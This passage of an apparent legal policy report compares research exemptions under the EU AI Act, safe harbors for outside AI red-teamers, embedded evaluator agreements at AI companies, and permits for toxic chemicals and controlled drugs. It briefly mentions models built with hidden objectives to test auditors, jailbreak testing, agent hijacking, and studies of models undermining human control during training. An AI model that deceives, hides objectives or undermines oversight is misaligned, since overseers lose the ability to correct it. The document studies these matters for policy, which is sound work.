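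The exemption is less clear when a chemistry group builds a research assistant around a commercial language model. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", so the assistant may be exempt even though the model inside it is not. That would be sensible, since the company that sells the model already has duties for it.

### Scientific and product-oriented research

Pistillo distinguishes science from product development by the scale and purpose of the work, two criteria borrowed from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. By these criteria, researchers are doing science when they train a small model with a deliberate flaw to study how the flaw behaves, while engineers are developing a product when they make a company's training runs use its processors more efficiently.

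A project's scale is a poor guide to whether it is scientific, as Pistillo partly concedes, because CERN's particle collider is enormous and plainly scientific. Purpose is a better guide but is difficult to apply inside an AI company. A team may publish a new training method as a scientific paper, and its employer may then use the method in the next product. If that possibility is enough to rule out a "sole" scientific purpose, very little research at such a company will qualify for the exemption.

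### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The definition of these models, in Article 3(63), excludes those that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above the threshold that can only transcribe speech does not count. The Commission raised the threshold after a public consultation. It decided that several of its earlier reference models, which academic groups and research non-profits had trained only for research, were unrepresentative of the models the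 Act should cover. Many university models will therefore fall outside the general-purpose rules because they are small, and no one will have to examine their purpose.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

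### When the exemption ends

A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model through an API or a cloud service has clearly placed it on the market. The position is less clear for a company that sells a specialised model only to laboratories, because all the use is scientific. Article 2(6) does not require the supply to be non-commercial, but it mentions only putting into service, not placing on the market, so the seller could not safely rely on it.

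Free release is harder to judge. The European Commission lists the first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, but the Act also requires the supply to take place in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission refers to the Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product rules, for what counts as commercial. Under the handbook, a non-profit can act commercially, depending on how regularly it supplies the product, the product's characteristics and the non-profit's intentions. One upload by a doctoral student is unlikely to count as commercial activity, but a university that maintains a model for years and promotes it to companies is probably acting commercially.

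Even a non-commercial release may not qualify for the exemption in Article 2(6). Pistillo cites Hacker and colleagues, who argue that a public release is unlikely to have science as its sole purpose. Their argument is convincing for weights under the MIT licence, which allows use for any purpose, but less so for a model like SHARE, whose licence forbids commercial use.

The Act relieves providers of open-source models of some paperwork, but the Commission does not accept a licence as open source if it limits users to research or non-commercial purposes. It also rejects licences with user thresholds like Meta's, and any arrangement in which academics use a model for free while companies pay. A university that restricts its model to science may therefore have no obligations under the Act if Article 2(6) applies, but if it does not, the university may have more obligations than one that lets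 everybody use its model.

A developer cannot avoid the duties by selling only a finished application. Under recital 97, a general-purpose model also counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into one of the developer's own systems and then markets that system or puts it into service.

Use inside an organisation can also end the exemption. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If a university's admissions office began ranking applicants with a language model from the computer science department, the model would probably lose its exemption even if the university never released it.

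### A university model from training to sale

Suppose a university trains a language model with eight billion weights on three trillion tokens. A common estimate of the computation is six times the product of these two numbers, or about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, which is just above the threshold. The university has no duties under the Act during training, although copyright and data protection law still apply.

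The university then publishes the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. If this counts as a commercial activity, the university becomes the model's provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four main duties for providers based in the EU:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
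- publish a summary of the training content.

The open licence removes the first two duties. The others still apply because published weights reveal little about the data used to train them. The website that hosts the files is not a provider.

Next, a recruitment company fine-tunes the model on five billion tokens of CVs and job advertisements. The Commission would treat the company as the provider of a modified model only if the change was significant, and its indicator is whether the fine-tuning took more than a third of the original computation. Since the number of weights is the same, that threshold is about a trillion tokens, 200 times what the company used, so the company has no duties for the model.

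This indicator is convenient but rather crude. The Stanford group needed only three hours of training to turn LLaMA into Alpaca, a model that could follow instructions. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach its threshold and says it may change its approach.

Finally, the company sells a service that ranks job applicants. It is now the provider of an AI system, and the employers who use the service are deployers with duties of their own. Recruitment systems are high-risk under the Act, so the company will have to manage risks, check the quality of its data and document the system.

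Under Article 25, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Open-source tools and components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. A university that gave away a general-purpose model could therefore have to make such an agreement with a company it has never heard of, if that company uses the model in a high-risk system.

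The rule is more lenient for someone who published a complete system that another company later turns into a high-risk one. That company becomes the provider, and the original provider normally has to help it with documentation and known faults. The original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly stated that nobody should change the system into a high-risk one, so a university should include that statement whenever it releases a system.

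### Whether duties reach back to the training

If the university is the model's provider, its duties also cover training done before publication. The summary has to describe the content used for training, and the copyright policy has to cover the model's whole lifecycle, which the Commission says begins at the start of the main training run. A laboratory that kept no record of its sources will have trouble meeting these duties when it publishes the model. But the Act does not make the earlier training unlawful, and the recruitment company does not inherit the university's duties. Even if the company had passed the one-third threshold, it would have had to account only for its own changes and data.

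Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They need not retrain a model if they cannot do so for past actions, if information about the data is missing, or if recovering it would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify any such case. The guidelines contain no such allowance for newer models.

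The AI Act requires a provider's copyright policy to include respecting rights reservations, but a university may lawfully ignore those reservations when it mines works under copyright law's research exception. A policy for complying with copyright law can hardly require more than the law itself does, so the university could probably explain that it had relied on the exception.

The gap is larger if the university's release was not commercial. The university then has no duties as a provider, and the recruitment company has none for the model because its fine-tuning was too small. Under the guidelines, if a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded its model from the EU market, a company that brings the model to the EU in its own system counts as the model's provider. The Commission could apply the same rule to models from exempt research. The company would have the real burden of describing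 training data it had never seen, but it could choose a model whose makers had published the information. Without such a rule, a model can pass from a university into a product and nobody has to account for its training data, which makes data laundering easier.

### The 2026 amendments

The amending regulation of 8 July 2026 left Articles 2(6) and 2(8) and the definition of a general-purpose model unchanged, but it postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The recruitment company's duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. Developers of AI for such products may now also test it in real-world conditions, under the Act's safeguards, before marketing it.

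Drug and device makers had asked how the research exemptions apply to pre-clinical research and product development. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* promises to prioritize guidance on this. That guidance is needed because the 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models do not discuss either exemption.

### Harm before release

Critics of the market test object that a powerful model can do harm before anyone sells it. Thieves may steal the weights, or the developer may give the model wide access to the developer's own computers. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The company later set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month that it had met the goal. Pistillo describes the fear that models that design and train their successors could advance faster than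 people can understand or control.

Pistillo argues that the Act already covers much of this internal use. A developer that uses its own AI system has put it into service, and a model needs to be part of such a system to do most useful work. Under recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market. But the same recital says that the duties for models should "in any case not apply" to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this sentence only in a footnote, although it is the best argument against him. A company could say that its current products work well without the model designing the next one, and a regulator could answer that the next product depends on that model. The Commission's guidelines do not settle the point.

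The Act does impose some duties before release on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about seventy times as many as the university's model used. The developer should estimate the computation before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. It must also assess risks and protect the weights during development. These duties clearly apply to a model intended for the EU market, but a developer that plans to use its model only internally could argue that it is exempt from them.

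There is also a strong case for exempting research. Most experiments never become products, and a small laboratory could not document every experiment as if it might become one. Safety researchers sometimes build a model with a hidden objective to test whether auditors can find it. A duty to remove dangerous behaviour during development could prevent such experiments. Recital 25 says that even exempt research should meet recognised ethical and professional standards.

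This argument justifies a broad exemption for the fruit fly model and for nearly everything that universities train. It is much weaker for a company's most capable model, which the company may use heavily long before releasing it. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models. The EU could apply its duties for the largest models from the start of training, whether or not the developer plans to sell them. Few universities could afford a training run of that size, so this would do little harm to science.

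## Legal protection for researchers who test AI systems

People outside AI companies find many of the flaws in the companies' models. A tester might check whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, repeats private data or treats job applicants differently by race. The terms of service usually forbid users from provoking such answers, so the tester needs the company's permission or a safe harbor, a promise or rule that protects people from lawsuits, prosecution or bans if they follow stated conditions.

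Testing also produces research artifacts, such as reports of flaws, collections of test prompts, benchmarks and software tools. Testers can sell these, and developers can train models on them. Most safe harbors cover the testing and have few rules about how the artifacts are used later.

### What testers risk

Most AI companies let people use their models only through an account, and they can close the account of anyone who breaks their usage policy. A tester who wants to know whether a model will write hate speech has to ask for some, and the company's monitoring software can't easily distinguish this request from one from someone who wants to use the hate speech. Losing the account may also stop the tester's other projects. Some companies give approved academics free credit, but these academics may still lose their accounts for such tests.

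*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper withholds most details to protect the researchers, but it does describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author, who found that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly without warning. Replacing a suspended account costs money, because companies may refuse refunds and block the user's credit card and email address.

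Testers also risk lawsuits from companies and criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer misuse law, which forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner has authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital locks, carries similar risks. In 2024 it was unclear how either law applied to someone who logs in with a valid password and then types an unusual request. OpenAI had already argued, in its defence against the *New York Times*, that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

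It is hard to say how much research these risks prevent. Longpre and colleagues rely partly on informal discussions with other testers, and they acknowledge that these leave out people who gave up before starting. They also have an interest in freer access, since many of them test models themselves. But they observe that much testing concentrates on Meta's downloadable models, which supports their case because researchers who run a model on their own computers don't risk having an account closed.

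### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for security research, which covers problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. These safe harbors did not clearly protect someone who tested a model for bias or harmful answers. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a process for appealing a suspension. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained somewhat unclear.

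The proposal asks companies for two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbor, under which a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. The company treats their testing as authorised under computer misuse law, makes no claim against them for bypassing digital locks, and waives any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sues a researcher, the company makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

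The technical safe harbor deals with account suspensions, which a promise not to sue does not prevent. Under it, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers an appeal and restores accounts it suspended wrongly. The company also may not restrict research merely because the results could harm its interests.

In return, researchers have to:

- test only the systems that the company's policy covers;
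- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid violating privacy, destroying data or disrupting the service for other users;
- stop if they come across other people's data, report this at once and delete all copies.

Companies can object that anyone caught misusing a model will claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues offer two solutions. A university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse through their accounts. Alternatively, researchers could register their plans with the company, which would check a flagged account against its registration before deciding whether to suspend it. Both would stop most impostors, but they favour people backed by an institution. An independent artist like Southen might not qualify under either, even though his findings are the kind a company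 might prefer not to see.

A company's promise also cannot protect anyone from criminal law. In some countries it is illegal to generate certain images even as a test, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, create safe harbors of their own. Three of them, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, took the proposal to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024). Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

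### The Copyright Office's decision

Testers also asked for an exemption from the ban on breaking digital locks in the same 2024 round that widened the exemption for text mining. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption covering research on bias in generative AI. Academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection for security research, wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" more broadly, including discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful output. NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, supported an exemption.

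The Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, thought the testers' use of the software was probably lawful under copyright law. But in the Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she recommended against an exemption from section 1201, the law on digital locks, because that law was not what blocked the testers. The companies run their models on their own computers and can shut anyone out regardless of section 1201. She cited Longpre and colleagues' own statement that legal protection does not prevent suspensions.

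She also thought the testers were probably not breaking digital locks. Most district courts have held that logging in with a valid password is not circumvention, even if the owner hasn't authorised the use. This applies even to a researcher who opens a new account after a ban. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Office reached the same conclusion about exceeding request limits and about prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The Librarian of Congress adopted the recommendation in full.

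Testers therefore lost the petition but gained an argument they can use if a company threatens to sue them under section 1201. However, the Register added in a footnote that her finding was "not an approval of this conduct", and a company can still sue for breach of contract. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also warns that section 1201 probably still bars researchers from breaking encryption to study a model for reasons other than security.

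The decision left open whether commercial testers deserve protection, because the Office rejected the exemption on other grounds. The academics had said that their uses would be non-commercial, and a group representing copyright owners replied that the proposed exemption was not limited to such uses. An official, Suzy Wilson, said that the decision was not a judgment on the policy behind the proposed research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

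### The Justice Department's policy and HackerOne's framework

In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the computer misuse law for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the information they obtain "primarily" to promote security or safety.

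The policy covers only federal criminal charges, so it does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. It also may not protect someone who tests a hiring system for racial bias, because bias is not normally a security flaw. The department supported protection for AI research in the Copyright Office proceeding and later said it was exploring protection for people who report AI flaws. But Ilona Cohen said in early 2026 that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". She is chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance.

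HackerOne published its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* on 20 January 2026. A company that adopts it commits not to sue or report good-faith testers, and exempts them, on a limited basis, from terms of service that would interfere with the research. The statement covers unintended behaviour as well as security flaws, so a test for racial bias can qualify.

This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but it has no appeals process or promise to restore suspended accounts. It also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a bank builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model, the bank can authorise tests of its own system but not of OpenAI's, and it may be hard to test one without the other.

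HackerOne's guidance improves on the policies that Longpre and colleagues criticised. Under the guidance, a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and should not withdraw protection after the fact. If the two sides disagree, they should look to accepted practice in the field. But this is advice on how to apply the statement, which does not itself provide for an independent judge.

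It is unclear how many AI developers have adopted the framework. HackerOne (2026) named no adopters in its launch announcement. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but customers have to switch on the AI safe harbor separately. Companies that have done so display a badge on their HackerOne page, which testers can check before they start.

The big developers mostly prefer their own programmes. OpenAI commissions work from a network of testers it has selected, and in March 2026 it opened a public programme that pays for reports of safety problems, such as an outsider hijacking a user's AI agent. The programme excludes jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, but OpenAI invites researchers to apply for occasional private campaigns on certain subjects, including biological risks (OpenAI, 2026). Payment attracts skilled testers, but OpenAI chooses what they examine.

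### What a tester may do with the results

Suppose a university group writes 2,000 questions to find out whether chatbots give dangerous medical advice. It tests one company's chatbot, reports the failures and publishes a paper. A year later, two members start a company that sells the questions and the scoring software to hospitals. A developer then offers to buy the chatbot's recorded answers to train a model.

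The main American texts have few rules on these sales:

| | Payment | Disclosure | Other uses of the results | Rival models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | No rule | Report promptly, usually wait 90 days before publishing | Terms of service waived only for the research | No rule |
| Justice Department's definition | No rule | No rule | Information must primarily promote security or safety | No rule |
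| HackerOne's statement | Withholding findings until someone pays may break the rules | Report to the company while its programme is active | Information must primarily promote the safety or security of the tested system or its users | Training or copying a system to create a competing product may break the rules |

None of these texts requires testing to be non-commercial. This makes sense, because many security researchers test systems for a living, and companies reward them for reporting flaws. HackerOne objects to something closer to extortion, where somebody finds a flaw and won't describe it until the company pays.

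The group could probably sell its questions under all three, because it wrote them itself and hospitals would use them to make patients safer. HackerOne's wording fits least well, because it refers to the safety of the tested system and the people who use it, which leaves out hospitals that use other chatbots. The Justice Department's definition also covers the safety of similar systems and their users, so a benchmark that compares ten models would fit it more easily, at least where the flaws concern security.

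Selling the recorded answers is riskier because the sale could count as helping to create a competing product if the developer wants them for a rival chatbot. HackerOne's statement does not define "competing". A small model that warns hospitals about dangerous advice does a different job from a chatbot, but it might compete with a safety filter that the chatbot's maker also sells.

The lack of rules does not necessarily mean permission. Longpre and colleagues would waive the terms of service only "for the limited purpose of your model research", and HackerOne also limits its exemption. Once the research is over, the ordinary terms still apply to how the research group uses the model's answers. Such terms often forbid training competing models on a model's output, as OpenAI's did when Stanford researchers built Alpaca. But a developer that buys the answers may never have accepted the terms,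 so the company whose model was tested might have a claim only against the research group.

Companies' own policies can be much stricter. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy protects people who test "for the sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability to report. If the two members were already planning their company when they ran the tests, Anthropic could argue that they had a second purpose. The policy also requires researchers to notify the company before disclosing a flaw, though Anthropic says it only wants to coordinate the timing.

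Cohere had the clearest lasting limit in the 2024 review. It permitted tests designed to provoke forbidden output, but testers had to report that output immediately and could use it only to document the results responsibly. A research group could therefore write its paper but could not sell the dangerous answers to anyone, even a developer who wanted to train a model to recognise them. The rule did not clearly restrict selling the questions.

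### Contracts for evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers see only what a company shows its users. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting selected evaluators work inside their companies, with access to internal models and documents. These evaluators have contracts, so they don't need to worry about a sudden ban, but the company has more say over what they publish.

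Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR staff work with company equipment and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove sensitive information. METR took no payment for its first report under this access, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

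METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a right of redaction can matter. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to the report, the evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This is a plausible safety reason, but it is also a commercial one, and readers can't tell which mattered more.

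METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. This protection is valuable because readers at least know they have to take part of the argument on trust. In an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that no redactions were important to its conclusions except those noted in the report (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

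OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the most detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work, and must approve the staff.

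Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if these removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. The agreement forbids Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because those models may be more capable than the ones on sale, and the public has no other way to learn about them. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted report and can act on it, but outsiders will not know what it contains.

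Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, shares this view but welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily. Transluce plans to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access.

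The published terms are much less clear about commercial use. Transluce makes a tool called Docent for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and it may run some of its own tools on OpenAI's models. Apollo Research promotes a tool called Watcher on the same page as its announcement. Experience inside OpenAI could help both organisations improve such tools, but neither announcement explains whether they may use it for this. Redaction rights don't settle the question, because they apply to a report and not to what an engineer has learned. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", which may deal with part of the problem.

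Better tools would probably make other companies' models safer too, so a ban on all later use would be a mistake. But an evaluator's independence could suffer if its product depends on access that the company can refuse to renew. Anthropic's requirement that evaluators hold no shares in the company addresses only part of this problem. A contract could ask evaluators to disclose any product that has benefited from their inside access, so that readers of their reports could judge their independence.

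### Good faith at the time of the test or lasting limits

A safe harbor works best if testers know before they start whether it covers them. If a company could withdraw protection because of how they used the results a year later, careful researchers might avoid testing. The Hamburg courts gave LAION certainty by judging its copying on the purpose it had at the time. The case for treating AI testing the same way is stronger because it harms fewer people. Photographers may lose income when a company uses a research dataset, but hardly anyone loses when hospitals buy a good set of medical questions for testing AI. The tested company's reputation may suffer, but a true report of the same flaws would also damage it.

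The Justice Department's definition and HackerOne's statement don't fully provide this certainty. Both depend on whether the information "is used primarily" for security or safety, and nobody can know all its uses on the day of the test. HackerOne advises companies not to withdraw protection later, but says protection never applied if there is clear evidence of bad faith. A company could cite a later sale as that evidence. The safest reading is that the sale matters only if it shows what the tester intended from the start, but neither document states this.

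Some lasting limits are still necessary. A safe harbor that prevents suspensions would be very useful to a company that wanted to collect a rival's output in bulk and train its own model on it. Such a company could report a few real flaws to look like a tester, and judging only its conduct during the test might not expose the plan. A ban on using the output to train a rival model would remove the motive. The ban protects the tested company's market, but it restricts honest testers little if it is narrow enough to allow safety filters and other tools that don't replace the original product.

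Dangerous results also need lasting limits on how they are shared, even if no one profits from them. A set of prompts that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon could do more harm posted free on a website than sold to a developer who wants to fix the problem, yet a rule against commercial use would block only the sale. A 90-day delay before publication is enough for flaws a company can fix in that time, but it doesn't make instructions for making a weapon safe to publish.

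These limits could apply to particular materials without removing the tester's original protection. Someone who broke a promise about the recorded answers would be liable for that breach, but the company couldn't treat the whole test as hacking. The university group could sell its questions without asking anyone, sell the harmless answers to a developer of safety filters, and keep the dangerous ones confidential. Adding these terms to the existing texts would take only a few sentences, and a tester could read them before opening an account.

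## Research permits for toxic chemicals and controlled drugs

Scientists need nerve agents to test antidotes, and they need banned drugs to find out whether any have medical uses. Governments allow this work but control the material for as long as it exists, so its purpose must remain acceptable after purchase. In the United States, a company that turns a banned drug into a medicine needs new authorisations before selling it. Patent law similarly distinguishes testing a patented drug from selling it.

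### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Its strictest rules apply to Schedule 1 chemicals, which include the nerve agent sarin and the toxins ricin and saxitoxin. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows a country to hold or use these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Protective work means defence against toxic chemicals, such as testing gas masks. The country may have only the types and amounts that these purposes justify. It may never hold more than one tonne in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

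Any of the four purposes can be commercial. Chlormethine, for example, is both a Schedule 1 chemical and a cancer medicine. But industrial use is not one of the four, so a company that discovered an industrial use for a Schedule 1 chemical could not get permission for it from anyone. Companies can use less restricted toxic chemicals in their factories because the treaty's general definition of lawful purposes, which India's treaty authority NACWC reproduces, includes industry and agriculture.

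The treaty also limits where people may make these chemicals:

| Place of production | Purposes | Limit per year | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per country | All four | Only the country's one-tonne limit | Yes |
| One further facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g each | No |

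At the small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. An inspector can check both limits even when the plant is idle, and a government could not quickly produce a large arsenal with such equipment.

A government must declare a new facility at least 180 days before it starts work. Every year, the government reports how much of each chemical the facility made, used, stored and sent elsewhere, and the recipient and purpose of each shipment. It must also forecast the next year's production. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, visit the facilities and monitor them with instruments installed on site.

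At the 10 kg facilities, inspectors check that the quantities of chemicals are consistent with the declared purpose. This gives them evidence of purpose that the courts in the copyright cases mostly lacked. A laboratory that declares a small study of antidotes but makes several kilograms of nerve agent has to explain the difference, whatever its staff say they intended.

A country may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member of the treaty and only for the four purposes. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days in advance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)* (2006) requires American companies to notify their own government 45 days ahead. The receiving country may not pass the chemicals on to a third. A dataset licence usually relies on each recipient to repeat the conditions to the next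 one, but many don't. The treaty avoids this problem across borders by allowing only one transfer.

The members have relaxed the notice period once. Since October 1999, governments have been allowed to wait until the time of transfer to give notice for up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use, according to OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. A hospital or testing laboratory may need such a sample quickly, and the amount is far too small for a weapon.

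The exemption for laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year is a larger gap. It spares university chemists a lot of paperwork and saves the OPCW from inspecting many small laboratories. But 100 grams of a nerve agent could kill many people, and the limit applies to each laboratory separately. The treaty leaves national governments to supervise these laboratories, so the exemption's safety depends partly on how carefully each government does this.

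### Registration for research on banned drugs

The US Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Its schedule I, which is unrelated to the treaty's Schedule 1, covers drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin and LSD. Doctors cannot prescribe these drugs, but scientists can study them if they register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

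Suppose a pharmacologist wants to test a schedule I drug on rats. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Research protocols*, she has to submit a research protocol that gives:

- her name, qualifications and publications;
- the purpose of the study and the amount of the drug she needs;
- the number of rats, the dose, the way she will give it and the length of the project;
- the place where she will work and how she will store the drug securely.

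The DEA sends the protocol to the health department, where staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review it. According to an internal FDA procedure, the department must comment on the study's scientific merit and the investigator's qualifications. To test the drug on people, she would instead submit the application that the FDA requires for any trial of a new drug, along with her security arrangements.

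The permission covers only the study in the protocol. If the pharmacologist needs more of the drug, she must send a request to the DEA by registered mail. She may buy the extra amount once the postal receipt comes back, but she may not use it until the FDA approves. For a different experiment, she needs a supplemental protocol, which the agencies process in the same way as an original one, according to FindLaw's *Action on applications for research in Schedule I substances* (2025). European copyright law, by contrast, lets a university keep its copies for other scientific research.

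Institutions also set their own rules. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory in California, requires a written record of who held, moved, analysed and disposed of each controlled substance, and an identifiable person must have custody of it at all times. An inspector can use these records to compare what the laboratory bought with what it used, and check that the remainder is still in storage.

A drug stays in schedule I because it has no accepted medical use, but that status makes it harder for scientists to show that it has one. A pharmaceutical company can accept the delay if it expects to sell a medicine, but a university researcher with a three-year grant may well study a different drug instead.

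### The HALT Fentanyl Act

The U.S. Congress tried to reduce the delay with its *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), which President Trump signed on 16 July 2025. The act is mainly about trafficking. It permanently placed substances related to fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid, in schedule I. It defines them by their chemical structure, so a chemist can no longer escape the controls by slightly altering the molecule to make an unlisted substance. But the act also eased research on every schedule I substance, according to Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025).

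Some scientists can now give notice instead of waiting for approval. A researcher registered for schedule I or II drugs may start work 30 days after sending the DEA the name and quantity of the drug, proof that the project qualifies and proof that state law allows the work. If the researcher has no such registration, the agency has 45 days to grant one or begin proceedings to refuse it. To qualify, a project must either involve a drug that the FDA has cleared for human trials or have funding from the health, defence or veterans' department. A privately funded animal study would therefore not qualify unless it involved a drug with that clearance. Another federal body has usually looked at a qualifying project before the DEA receives the notice or application.

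The act also removes some duplicate paperwork:

- colleagues can work under one researcher's registration, if the DEA does not object within 30 days;
- one registration can cover several sites in the same city or county, if one institution controls them all;
- a registered researcher who adds a second drug from the same or a less restricted schedule does not need a new inspection;
- researchers can make small quantities of a drug for their own study, or develop a dosage form for a future trial, without registering as manufacturers.

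Congress removed some requirements for advance approval but kept rules that make the drug traceable. Researchers who use the notice procedure may possess only the amounts listed in their notice, and they must tell the DEA about every site. A researcher who lets colleagues share a registration is responsible for what they do with the drug and can lose the registration if one of them diverts it.

The changes have been slow to reach laboratories. The attorney general missed the six-month deadline for issuing rules, which fell on 16 January 2026, according to a congressional press release on Capitol Releases. Students for Sensible Drug Policy, an advocacy group that had opposed the wider fentanyl ban, reported in *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026) that the government had still published no interim rules in July. The act's changes took legal effect on the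 day it was signed, even without rules, so an eligible scientist could arguably send a notice anyway. But unauthorised possession of a schedule I drug is a crime, so few scientists will want to risk relying on that argument.

### Epidiolex

Epidiolex is an oral solution of cannabidiol (CBD), which GW Pharmaceuticals extracts from cannabis plants. During its development, American law treated it as a schedule I drug. The company made it abroad and needed a permit for each import, and doctors who gave it to patients in American trials needed a schedule I research registration. These permissions allowed the company to test the drug but not sell it.

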